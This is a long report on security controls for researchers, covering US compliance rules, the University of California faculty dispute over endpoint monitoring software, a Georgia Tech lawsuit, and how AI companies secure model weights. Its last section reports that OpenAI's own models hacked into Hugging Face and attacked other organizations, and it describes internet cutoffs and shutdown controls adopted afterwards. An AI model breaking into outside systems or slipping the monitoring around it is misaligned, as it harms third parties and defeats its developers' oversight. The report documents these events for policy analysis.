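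### American rules that lead to secure environments

U.S. federal rules increasingly push researchers toward secure environments. Most of these rules rely on NIST SP 800-171, the standard for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI). The 2020 version lists 110 requirements, including limiting access to authorized people, recording what users do, controlling where information can flow and using multi-factor login.

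Yang and colleagues point out that the standard is designed to protect confidentiality, and that each institution has to add its own measures for integrity and availability. Welch's objection to the standard is weak where confidentiality is the main concern, as with a contractor's unpublished engine data.

Universities often comply with the standard by confining work to a remote desktop or a closed room, though it requires neither. A professor could in principle meet all 110 requirements on a laboratory server, but would have to document each one and keep the evidence up to date, and few laboratories have anyone to do this. A university can meet most of the requirements once, in a central environment, and tell every affected project to work there.

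Since January 25, 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has applied NIST SP 800-171 to controlled-access human genomic data, which it releases only to approved researchers. Anyone who obtains or renews access must attest that the systems holding the data comply with the standard. Institutions abroad can use an equivalent international standard. The rule affects many biologists who have never worked for the military and used to analyze downloaded genomes on an ordinary campus cluster. Because NIH relies on attestation, a university can overestimate its systems' compliance without anyone noticing until something goes wrong.

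The Defense Department seeks more proof through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which began to appear in new contracts on November 10, 2025. Level 1 covers basic precautions for routine contract information, Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds protection against the most capable attackers. Most contractors could assess themselves in the first year, but many Level 2 contracts will require outside assessors from November 10, 2026. Research that a university is free to publish usually involves no CUI and so does not require Level 2.

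In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that a Level 2 certification, which lasts three years, would cost about \$105,000 for a small organization and \$118,000 for a larger one. These figures cover the assessment and yearly confirmations. The department excluded the cost of putting the controls in place, on the grounds that contractors with CUI already had to have them. A university that still lacked some of those controls would therefore pay much more. It would also have reason to take the rules seriously, since the government has sued Georgia Tech over its security on defense research.

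The cost of these rules does not show whether they have led American researchers to delay or abandon work. The Purdue survey measured what people knew about CUI, and its published results do not cover lost projects. The British figures do not show the effect of the American rules either, because they mostly reflect slow decisions by data owners, whereas an American biologist may have permission to use a genome but lack a compliant computer to put it on. NIH could learn much from its own records by comparing how many researchers renewed their access before and after January 2025, and checking how many of those who left had been active users.

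### Purdue's campus workflow

Purdue University tried to spare each project from interpreting the rules alone. The workflow that Yang and colleagues describe has 11 steps, most of which the university's offices carry out:

1. **Set the rules (steps 1–4).** The university defines who is responsible for what, reviews how its offices handle research contracts, sorts research into security levels and prepares training.
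2. **Build and approve the system (steps 5–9).** Staff decide what kind of data a system will hold, choose and install the controls, and test them before anyone uses the system. They record the remaining weaknesses in a plan for fixing them. A responsible person then accepts the remaining risk and signs the security plan.
3. **Keep it secure (steps 10–11).** Staff scan for new weaknesses, review who has access, and remind people who have missed their training.

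Yang and colleagues wanted a single process for taking in new projects and standard templates that the offices for sponsored research, human subjects, export control, computing and security could all use. Without these, a project leader who wins a contract might have to deal with each office separately. In Britain, Taylor and colleagues gave nearly the same information to a dozen organizations on forms with slightly different wording.

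Purdue's design has five levels, like the Turing design. Fundamental research, which the university can publish, stays on the ordinary shared cluster with firewalls and access logs. Sensitive research moves to storage with stronger controls. Health and student records also get restricted folders and closer monitoring. Export-controlled research runs on a separate cluster with physical protection, and classified government work runs on machines with no internet connection. Most scientists would stay on the first level and notice little change. This should limit the over-classification that Arenas and colleagues blamed for workarounds.

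The workflow can shorten the wait for a compliant system, particularly for the second project that uses it, since the controls and most of the documents already exist. It cannot speed up a sponsor that is slow to sign or remove legal restrictions. Purdue's export-controlled level admits only "US persons," a legal category that covers citizens, permanent residents and some refugees. A foreign doctoral student with the right training may therefore still be unable to join the project.

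## Disputes over security software on researchers' computers

A secure environment confines its strictest controls to a system that researchers log into for a particular project, but endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs continuously on the computer they use for everything else, sometimes including private email and tax returns. The best-documented dispute over EDR began in 2024 at the University of California (UC), where the Academic Senate gives the faculty of ten campuses a formal voice in decisions. Letters and committee minutes record it almost month by month.

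### The president's order

In a letter dated February 26, 2024, University of California (UC) president Michael Drake told the campus chancellors to meet a list of security targets by May 28, 2025. Every employee, including faculty, had to take security training. Campuses had to put multi-factor login on all their email systems, track every device on their networks, and install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on all the equipment that UC's standards covered. *Request for a freeze on the rollout of the new cybersecurity software* (Barish, 2025) reproduces the letter.

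Drake backed the targets with penalties. A campus that missed any of them would pay 15 percent more for cyber insurance. A unit that had not complied would pay some or all of the cost of a resulting incident, up to \$500,000, and its head would need the chancellor's approval for a merit raise.

Drake acted at the behest of the Regents, UC's governing board, according to the University Committee on Academic Computing and Communications (UCACC), which represents the Senate on computing. UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October say that UC's current security program began in 2015, after a large data breach at UCLA. UC suffered another breach in 2020, through software from an outside supplier, Accellion.

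UC chose an EDR product from a company called Trellix. University of California's *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) Overview* and UCLA's guidance for its own staff describe how it works:

1. A program on each computer looks for known attack patterns and suspicious activity.
2. When it finds a possible threat, analysts at a contractor, Mandiant, examine the data about the alert.
3. The analysts pass cases that need action to UC's security staff.
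4. Staff can delete a malicious file, run a script that collects system logs, or cut the computer off from the network so that an intruder cannot reach other machines.

### Thirteen objections

UCACC learned of the order weeks after Drake sent it, through rumors among technology staff. In a letter dated May 15, 2024, the committee supported strong security in principle but raised 13 points.

| Subject | Points | UCACC's objection |
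|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3, 8 | EDR can track web browsing, perhaps even on students' own computers at home |
| Performance | 3, 6 | Computers had run worse with the software, which could also delete files or shut a machine down with work unsaved; new email limits would disrupt work |
| Ownership of devices | 2, 4, 5 | UC does not give everyone a computer, and Drake had not defined which laptops, phones and sensors the order covered |
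| Old instruments and research systems | 11, 12 | Some instruments depend on computers too old to comply, and the effect on supercomputers was unclear |
| Lack of evidence | 9 | UCACC had seen no data showing that EDR, multi-factor login or training works |
| Lack of consultation | 1, 11, 13 | Drake had not consulted the faculty, and some campuses were barely consulting their research computing staff |
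| Penalties and cost | 7, 10 | Faculty could lose raises, and the order came with no clear source of money |

Several of these complaints arise from who owns the computers. UCACC argued that a company can control its employees' laptops because it bought them, but that most UC faculty own the devices they work on. UC could not afford to buy everyone a computer and replace it every few years.

The penalty on unit heads also depended on a chain of command that universities lack. UC's security policy defined a unit head so loosely that the term could include any professor with an outside grant. UCACC warned that the threat to raises would discourage faculty from applying for grants. Department chairs would have to answer for their colleagues, even though many chairs have no practical control over them.

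The complaint about old instruments was easier to resolve. NSF's 2025 guide for facilities lets them exempt equipment that cannot run security software, but UCACC could not tell whether a target of 100 percent allowed any exceptions.

The Senate's leaders endorsed the letter and sent it to Drake on June 6, 2024. His answer arrived nine months later, on March 7, 2025, according to UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for February, which the committee updated after the meeting. By then, less than three months remained before the deadline.

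### The vote and the refusal

UCACC's *Annual Report 2024-2025* acknowledges that most faculty had still not heard of the order in December 2024. At UC Davis, the security chief told the faculty computing committee that the campus security plan was confidential. As a result, according to UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), faculty had security responsibilities but could not find out what they were.

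By spring, many faculty were also worried about the federal government, which was investigating universities and revoking students' visas. Committee members reported in April 2025 that colleagues feared EDR could become a surveillance tool. "Lack of information seems to be breeding fear," according to UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month. As a precaution, some colleagues had moved their work to personal computers off the campus network, where the university could not protect their research data. Nobody counted how many people did this.

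At the same meeting, UCACC members said that better communication, oversight and limits on the software could probably resolve the concerns, and that UC might be worse off without EDR.

Other faculty wanted to stop the software altogether. More than 200 signed a letter in March asking for a delay, according to *UC faculty concerned over lack of consultation, privacy on cybersecurity software* (Saklawi, 2025). On May 29, UC Riverside's senate leaders asked their campus for a freeze. UC held an online information session on June 10 and published answers to common questions, according to the UC Riverside Academic Senate, but many faculty felt that UC had not listened.

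Two days later, the systemwide Assembly of the Academic Senate demanded the immediate suspension of Trellix and "any similarly invasive monitoring software" on faculty and researchers' computers. *Assembly Resolution on Use of Trellix and Similar Monitoring Software* (Cheung, 2025) gave the vote as 27 to 6, with 14 abstentions. An opponent of the software, drkev, called this an 82 percent supermajority in *UC Gives Trump Administration Access to All Faculty Computers*. That figure excludes the abstentions; 57 percent of all 47 members recorded voted for suspension.

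Williams (2025), UC's chief information officer, refused on Drake's behalf on July 11. He wrote that attacks on UC faculty and research were becoming more frequent and sophisticated, and that more than 600 colleges and universities used Trellix. He added that the software recorded information about files and processes, and that UC's electronic communications policy bound everyone who handled the data. He promised to keep consulting the Senate.

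### Login checks compared with EDR

Riverside's senate leaders rejected security software running permanently on personal computers, but they did not object to every control in Drake's order. Barish, who chaired the group, wrote that faculty widely accepted training and multi-factor login as "reasonable and relatively uncontroversial." He offered no survey to support this, but he had little reason to overstate faculty support for an order he was trying to stop.

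Drake imposed both controls in the same letter, with the same deadline and penalties, and did not consult faculty about either. Lack of consultation therefore cannot fully explain why EDR met so much more resistance.

At UC, EDR caused more trouble than multi-factor login, even though it takes no time from the user when it works properly. Multi-factor login interrupts people, as the campus surveys found, but only while they log in. EDR gives someone else power over the computer all day, including during private use.

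Multi-factor login also had the advantage that many faculty had used it for years. Stricter versions caused some complaints. UC San Francisco stopped offering phone calls and text messages as a second step, and faculty at Santa Cruz worried about a system that would work only with smartphones. Faculty can easily see how the stricter login for UC's payroll website benefits them, because UC had tightened it after thieves redirected employees' wages in 15 incidents, which affected 36 people and cost \$150,000.

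As a compromise, Riverside's leaders proposed keeping EDR off on a private computer until its owner connected to university systems. This would protect private use, but malware could steal a password before EDR came on. A separate work computer would avoid the problem. Barish reported that many Riverside faculty who could afford an extra computer had already bought one with their own money, while others found it too expensive.

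Lecturers also objected, because UC does not usually supply them with computers. Trevor Griffey, a history lecturer and union officer, told Saklawi that UC should either drop the requirement for lecturers or "buy us all computers."

Campus rules differed, so some of the dispute was about a rule that applied to faculty on one campus and not on another. UCLA required endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on personal devices used for university business. UC San Diego required it on university-owned machines and told users that downloading it did not waive their privacy rights under UC policy. UC Riverside temporarily suspended its requirements for personal devices.

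### The technical claims

In disputes about privacy, faculty often described what the software can do, while administrators described what UC allows its staff to do with it. Williams wrote that EDR does not monitor academic work, personal communications or browser history "for purposes unrelated to cybersecurity threats," which limits only the purpose of monitoring. According to Saklawi, UC's list of answers said that the software collects browser history if security staff consider it necessary, and UCLA's rules allow access to files without consent in some circumstances. Trellix's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the company may collect personal data connected with suspicious activity.

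Both sides can therefore be right, and the important question is whether anyone independent checks how staff use the software. In a presentation to researchers, UCLA (2021) said that an earlier version of the software kept data for a limited time and logged every action by security staff.

The University of Cambridge, which also uses Trellix on some computers, publishes more specific limits. It keeps event logs for 30 days, allows only designated security staff to see them, and keeps a six-month record of what those staff do. It also discloses that the logs include DNS queries, which show the names of the sites a computer contacts. This disclosure is more candid than UC's assurance that it does not use EDR to monitor people's browsers.

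Opponents misstated the software's history. The Council of UC Faculty Associations (CUCFA), which represented faculty groups on the ten campuses, wrote that Trellix had previously been FireEye, "a program that enabled a massive hack of its customers" (*Concerns Regarding UCOP Cybersecurity Mandate*, 2025). The attackers got in through an update to network-management software from another company, SolarWinds. FireEye was one of the victims, and it discovered the attack and made it public. The Assembly's resolution more accurately said only that hackers had breached FireEye.

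CUCFA's argument about centralization is much stronger. If every computer runs the same program with deep system privileges, one flaw can affect all of them. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a competitor of Trellix, crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Barish cited that failure and asked what would happen to a professor whose computer stopped working far from campus.

The Assembly also feared that the government could get faculty data without a warrant. Trellix belongs to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which companies and a federal agency share information about threats. The resolution contained no example of a member giving the government a university's research files, so this risk remains speculative.

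The American Association of University Professors (AAUP, 2025) added a better-founded concern, that the government can use a subpoena or court order to demand data UC holds. UC's privacy policy cannot override a valid court order. Deleting logs quickly would reduce this risk more reliably than a promise about how staff will use them.

There is little public evidence that EDR works. UCACC argued that UC's worst breaches came through suppliers' software or through people tricked into helping an attacker. EDR on a professor's laptop cannot stop a breach at a supplier, but it may catch a malicious program that a tricked user installs. UCACC therefore probably went too far in suggesting that attacks that relied on tricking people would have succeeded even with EDR.

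At UCACC's request, UC's security staff showed the committee a chart of 78 significant incidents from 2024. They later described incidents that EDR had prevented or would have prevented, but the annual report does not say how many. In December 2025, the committee's chair attended a confidential briefing on a recent attack that UC's security tools had detected and isolated. He then had to work out how to tell colleagues about it without revealing secrets. UC may have good reasons for confidentiality, but it prevents skeptical faculty from evaluating the evidence.

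Williams's figure of 600 institutions shows that Trellix is common, but not that it prevents attacks. The insurers found that UC's security had improved, partly because of EDR. Their view is more useful because they pay when they misjudge a risk.

Neither side published performance measurements. Barish reported that one colleague lost control of a mouse and keyboard after installing the tools, and CUCFA wrote that many faculty had incompatible systems and would have to abandon decades of data or struggle to convert their workflows. These reports are plausible but do not show how common the problems were. UC could have timed a few hundred research computers before and after installation.

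### A new president and a new vendor

James Milliken succeeded Drake as president in the summer of 2025. In October, he told the Assembly that UC had to balance privacy against security risk. Williams acknowledged that UC had communicated poorly, especially about privacy, and said he was forming a group to review the standards for EDR. By December, according to UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month, Milliken had paused systemwide messages about EDR until he could coordinate them better, though the pause did not apply to the software itself.

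Meanwhile, UC was looking for new security vendors and had received 31 proposals. The AAUP had already rejected CrowdStrike and the other likely alternatives, along with any other program that could monitor the activities or contents of faculty computers. In February 2026, the committee's chair was still pressing for more information about the contract negotiations (UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2026)).

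On April 24, UC officials told the committee that they had negotiated assurances on privacy, risk and legal liability. The vendor could divide computers into three tiers, which might give some users more flexibility, but each campus would have to work out the details. Every campus now had a process for people with a good reason to opt out, with a committee or an individual judging the risk case by case. Representatives from Riverside and UCLA still reported concern about EDR among their faculty (UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2026)).

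UC signed a systemwide agreement with CrowdStrike on July 18, 2026, at 61 percent below the initial price. UC Systemwide Procurement's *CrowdStrike* (2026) says that the contract includes UC's terms on data security and privacy. It credits procurement, legal, security, privacy and risk staff with negotiating the agreement, and lists no faculty representative.

The new terms address some of the faculty's concerns, but switching from Trellix to CrowdStrike does little to address concerns about faulty updates and federal ties. CrowdStrike issued the faulty update that Barish had cited, and it was a founding member of the same federal collaborative as FireEye's Mandiant division.

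The faculty associations still object to the Trellix mandate. In October 2026, CUCFA renamed itself the University of California Faculty Association (UCFA) and began a campaign for more spending on teaching and research. UCFA's *Reinvest in the Mission* (2026) cites the "disastrous Trellix mandate" as an example of administrators ignoring the Senate.

### Opposition and compliance

Senate votes and petitions are evidence of organized opinion, but they don't show how many people refused to install the software. The Assembly's 47 votes came from representatives, and the largest petition had just over 1,000 signatures, a small fraction of the faculty on ten campuses.

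UC's technology chiefs reported more than 90 percent compliance with security requirements by October 2025. That figure covers all the requirements, including training and multi-factor login, so it is not the share of professors running EDR. Employees who never objected to the requirements also raise the figure.

Widespread installation of endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does not necessarily mean that researchers approve of it. UCLA had passed 80 percent compliance by December 2024, even though many faculty were "stridently opposed" to EDR. At Berkeley, EDR had reached about 70 percent deployment by April 2025 because the campus added it to a standard software package. Some of those users probably never chose whether to install it, and worry grew as more of them found out it was on their computers.

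Better data would have separate counts for faculty and other employees, and for university and private computers. Each campus could also publish how many people asked for an exception, how many got one, and how many research computers stopped connecting to its network after the deadline.

### The hidden monitor at Berkeley

UC had already had a similar dispute in 2016. After the breach at UCLA's medical center, the president's office set up a system to analyze network traffic for signs of attack. The Senate Source's *Senate Responds to Cybersecurity Concerns* (2016) explains that officials did not consult faculty at first or give details, because they were also preparing for legal proceedings over the attack.

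The University of California's monitoring equipment was on the network. It required nothing from users and put no software on their computers, although The UCSD Guardian's headline described it as spyware in faculty computers. A joint faculty and administrative committee at Berkeley told faculty that the equipment could capture all traffic entering and leaving the campus and store more than 30 days of it, which could include email and a list of websites visited. Officials had asked people who knew about the equipment to keep it secret, citing attorney-client privilege (The UCSD Guardian's *UC Office of the President Installed Spyware in Faculty Computers* (2016)).

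Times Higher Education's *University of California* (2016) quotes an email in which one professor warned colleagues that "secret monitoring is ongoing." UC's chief operating officer replied that university policy forbade using the data for anything except security, according to the faculty blog post *UCOP Ordered Spyware Installed on UC Data Networks* (2016). On February 1, Napolitano (2016), then UC's president, invited further debate in two of the university's governance committees. That July, the Senate's leaders passed a resolution on nonconsensual searches of electronic communications (Hare, 2016, *Academic Council Resolution on Non-Consensual Searches of Electronic Communications*).

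The Berkeley case shows that people can object to security software over privacy and secrecy even when it does not inconvenience them. Nobody lost time to the monitor or had to buy a second computer, yet a protest against it reached the president. A control that runs invisibly can therefore be harder to accept than a tedious one, particularly if people discover it for themselves.

Officials gave nearly the same answer in 2016 and 2025, that university policy prevents misuse. This did not satisfy many critics either time, because they wanted a say in the policy and a way to check that staff followed it.

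### A refusal at Georgia Tech

Two former members of the Georgia Institute of Technology's cybersecurity team sued over security at the university's Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defense research for the Defense Department. The government joined their case in August 2024 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*).

The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its complaint that Georgia Tech had failed to enforce basic security in the lab "in the face of resistance" from the professor who ran it. The Record reports that the professor, in a 2019 email, called installing antivirus software on the lab's computers "a nonstarter." University officials allegedly gave in and relied on substitutes, such as a firewall, that the government considered weaker (Skadden's *DOJ Enters First Intervention in Cybersecurity Qui Tam* (2024)).

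The government claimed that the Georgia Tech lab had no antivirus software until December 2021 and no security plan until at least February 2020. It also accused the university of giving the Defense Department a false security score of 98, based on a "fictitious" computing environment.

Georgia Tech denied the allegations and asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its contracts were not subject to the security rules (Mondaq's *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit for $875K*), broadly because they were for basic research. In September 2025, its research corporation settled for \$875,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* states that the claims are allegations only and that there has been no determination of liability.

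Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) quotes the university as saying afterward that the government had "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity," and that it had worked hard to explain its researchers' strong compliance efforts. The settlement was far below the potential penalty of more than \$90 million, and the Justice Department did not explain the amount. The case may have been weak, or both sides may simply have wanted to avoid a trial.

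If the allegations are true, even people who know a great deal about security may reject a particular control. Security researchers can have a practical reason to refuse antivirus software, since it would delete any malware they keep for study. That would justify exempting certain machines, but hardly every laptop in a lab.

The Trusted CI Framework might also have allowed a firewall as a substitute if someone with authority had accepted the risk and recorded the reason, although no organization can waive what a contract requires. The government described something much less formal, alleging that officials stopped insisting on the requirement.

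A vote of the University of California's systemwide Assembly did not stop the rollout of endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, but according to the government, one Georgia Tech professor with valuable contracts kept antivirus software out of his lab for years. A university that looks only at its senate's resolutions could miss resistance from individual professors, which may be more effective.

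### How far consultation helps

Jenson Wong, who chaired UCACC during the rollout, blamed much of the distrust on UC's failure to consult. He told Saklawi that administrators announced a requirement, but "you're not telling us the how, the why, the what and by when."

Faculty disagreed about how much power consultation should give them. UCACC wanted the Senate's endorsement before any substantive action. CUCFA's *Pause Trellix and Form a Working Group to Explore Cybersecurity Solutions* (2025) went further, requesting decision-making authority for the Senate and a majority vote of UC's permanent-track faculty on any further change to security policy. But Ahmet Palazoglu, who became the Senate's leader later that year, said the Senate advises on technology and does not control it. Williams could therefore promise "meaningful consultation" and still reject the Assembly's resolution.

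Campuses that consulted faculty more seem to have had less trouble. At Santa Cruz, faculty contributed from the beginning, the campus granted exceptions, and the rollout went fairly smoothly. San Diego's technology chief attended every meeting of the faculty computing committee. The committee's representative thought this built trust and limited resistance. At Merced, the technology chief consulted faculty broadly, and compliance with the security requirements rose from 88 to 99 percent in about four months.

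These comparisons come from committee members' reports and have other possible explanations. Merced is UC's smallest campus. It also added reminders about required training to its login page, which could explain much of the increase. In April 2025, after reaching 99 percent, it was still prioritizing staff and administrators for EDR, so the figure cannot mean that nearly every professor had the software. Santa Cruz also planned to enforce the rules through personnel actions, which may have persuaded people the consultation had not convinced.

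In fall 2023, the University of Illinois began introducing CrowdStrike on university-owned computers. It first collected feedback and ran a pilot, then wrote a separate plan with each unit's technology staff (University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity Improvement Initiative*). By limiting the project to its own computers, Illinois avoided the question that most divided UC. Its account shows how a university can introduce EDR gradually, but does not include faculty opinions of the result.

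In its May 2024 letter, UCACC asked how groups with old instruments could comply and which devices the order covered. UC could have answered both questions before setting a deadline, without weakening its defenses. Instead, faculty spent much of the next year guessing, and some decided their research was safest on a computer the university could not see. Earlier answers would probably not have satisfied the AAUP, which opposes any software that can monitor a professor's machine, but might have reassured people who mainly wanted to know whether their spectrometers would still work.

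## What the academic evidence predicts for research staff at AI companies

University of California faculty voted to suspend endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, runs EDR software on its employees' devices and restricts which programs those devices can run, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI companies have tightened security largely to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without its maker's safeguards.

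Academic findings are a reasonable starting point for predicting how research staff will respond to security controls. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that many of the leading companies began as research labs that prized openness. But their staff work for an employer that owns the computers and competes with other companies, so few findings apply unchanged.

### Published security measures

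In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable governments. They advised companies to keep weights in fewer places, give fewer people access to them and prepare for theft by insiders. Some companies have since described their own security practices.

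In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described some of its more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, although Claude helps with routine reviews.

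Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold weights. Because the weights are so large, the limit makes them slow to steal. Anthropic has not published its limits, but as an illustration, suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. A complete copy could leave in 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but would take 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff time to notice. A 5-megabyte file of graphs would still leave in four seconds at the lower rate. Anthropic called the control experimental and said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

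Anthropic designed the 2025 standard to stop criminals, corporate spies and employees with no access to the systems that process weights. It did not cover employees who had or could request such access, or governments that target the company specifically. The standard therefore did not have to stop theft by the researchers who work most closely with the weights.

Controls aimed at staff have grown since then. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarized a Financial Times report that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risk. Meta bars employees outside its Superintelligence Lab from the lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

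OpenAI has limited what its staff can see of one another's work. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a system called "tenting," under which only approved members of a project can see its code and data or discuss it. The company also required fingerprint scans for entry to sensitive labs, blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval, and kept some systems offline.

OpenAI introduced its newest controls after a different kind of incident, in which its own models hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI then removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that a person or program holds all the time (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In October it announced that its most advanced models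 would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system automatically stops a training job if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet, and staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

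Published measures may be stricter than daily practice. Anthropic's planned improvements included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls," so some work was evidently taking place outside the standard rules in 2025. Two outside research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on the models that companies use themselves (Gioino, 2026, in *'We can't trust them completely'*). A researcher who doesn't complain about a control may be on a team that it doesn't yet cover.

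### What staff have said

There appears to be no public survey of how research staff at AI companies feel about these measures. The direct evidence comes mostly from reporters' sources and former employees, and the most common complaint in it is that security was too weak.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They objected that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects outside their own work. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict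 access rules, and does not keep model weights in the main repository.

The New York Times described a second set of warnings in a story that The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before OpenAI's newest models attacked other organizations, two employees wrote to executives that the company was not monitoring those models properly during tests. According to the story, executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

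In these accounts, some OpenAI staff demanded more security and executives hesitated, whereas the president demanded it and faculty resisted at the University of California. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

The complaints do not show that most researchers want tighter controls on themselves. They came from a handful of employees who were unhappy about lax security, and a colleague who found the rules tiresome would have had less reason to call a journalist. These employees also complained about how models behaved and how much other employees could see, but someone with both concerns could still resent losing access to a colleague's code.

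The evidence on how security measures burden research is somewhat better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that meeting its higher standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its most advanced research. OpenAI stopped certain jobs on its research computers and reviewed them individually before resuming them. A quarter of its product engineers took part in a security "sprint" to find and fix weaknesses (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026)).

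Anthropic wrote that its stricter code reviews had not significantly slowed engineering. It gave no measurements, and the statement did not cover two-person approval or limits on outgoing traffic. OpenAI's admission of delays is more credible because a company facing competition has little to gain by announcing them, though OpenAI also wanted to show that it was taking the July incident seriously. Neither company has published how much time an individual researcher loses to its controls.

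### How the settings differ

Most of the California dispute was about computers that faculty had bought themselves or also used privately. An AI company can issue every employee a laptop, and Anthropic manages how its laptops are set up. Employees who want privacy can use their own computers for personal things, and people with high salaries can easily afford one. This removes the objection UC lecturers raised when they asked the university to buy them computers.

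Companies also have more formal power over researchers than universities do, since their staff have neither tenure nor a faculty senate. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Their departure gives colleagues a strong reason to comply with the rules, though OpenAI's statement does not show what the three researchers thought of them.

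Curi reported pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and wrote that top researchers have "enormous leverage over their employers." A company that fears losing one of them may quietly exempt that person from a security control. The closest academic parallel is the alleged refusal of antivirus software at Georgia Tech. Researchers at a company are therefore more likely to resist controls through private bargaining than through a vote, and outsiders will see less of that resistance.

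Staff at AI companies can also see what the controls protect, because they know that their models are worth stealing and that the danger is real. Many academic scientists, by contrast, work with public data and doubt that anyone would attack them. In October 2026, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that foreign governments might pressure employees. Such cases make controls easier to justify, but they also mean the company has to treat its own staff as a possible threat.

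Many employees own shares in the company, so they lose money if a rival steals its work. Academic scientists accept embargoes and blinded analysis partly because the secrecy benefits them, and owning shares could similarly make employees more willing to accept security controls. The incentive is limited, though, because a researcher who owns 0.01 percent of the company bears only that fraction of the fall in its value after a theft, but all the frustration of a delayed experiment. Shares also reward speed, and employees may see a slow approval as a greater threat to the share price than an unlikely theft.

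The long delays that British researchers described should be rarer at an AI company, because it controls the data, the computers and the approvals itself. It can also afford more help. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. Energy Department laboratories spent about 0.5 percent of their budgets on security. These are different measures, but they suggest a large gap in resources.

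AI researchers will probably tolerate much less delay than university researchers. A team that hopes to release a model before a competitor may resent a two-day wait as much as a university team resents a two-month wait. Executives feel the same pressure, so they may drop a slow control before staff get used to it.

AI researchers who are unhappy with security controls have different options from academics. Some UC faculty moved to private computers, but this would be of little use to an AI researcher, because large experiments need the company's computers and often its model weights. AI researchers can instead ask for an exception, choose a project with fewer restrictions, or take a job elsewhere. A company that surveys only its current staff will miss the people who left, just as surveys of secure environments miss scientists who refuse to work in them.

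### Predictions for six controls

The table applies the academic findings to companies that develop the most advanced models. Confidence refers to how well the evidence supports each prediction, and the last column gives a result that would count against the prediction.

| Control | Academic finding | Difference at a company | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
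| Multi-factor login and hardware keys | Most users find it annoying but easy; lockouts and unattended programs cause the worst trouble | The employer supplies the keys and can replace them quickly | Nearly all staff comply and few object, except where it interrupts automated work | High | Login records and staff surveys show widespread lockouts or opposition during ordinary work |
| Monitoring software | UC faculty opposed it over privacy, ownership and trust | The company owns the laptops and can require it | Staff accept malware detection on work laptops but object to monitoring of personal devices or of dissent | Medium | Staff organize against ordinary malware detection on company laptops |
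| Outgoing-traffic limits | Users like fast transfers, but many with slow ones never complain | Weights are huge, while most everyday results are small | Most staff notice nothing; teams that move large files seek exceptions | Medium | Staff who export only small files report as much delay as teams that move large ones |
| No internet | Many researchers tolerate a closed system if it has the software they need | The company can stock it well, and current rules apply to training jobs more than to people | Staff accept it for training but resist it for everyday research | Medium | Researchers work offline for months without losing time or asking for exceptions |
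| Output checking | Checks can be slow and costly, and waits are a frequent complaint | Staff produce results constantly and face fast competition | Companies automate routine checks and keep human review for weights and publications | Medium | A company checks routine results by hand for a year without a backlog or growing exemptions |
| Need-to-know limits on code and results | Little direct evidence; scientists accept some secrecy that they choose | Teams build on one another's work, but the secrets are valuable | Staff object to this more than to the other five controls, and senior people get wider access | Low | Restricted teams rate it no worse than the other controls and lose no more staff or time than open teams |

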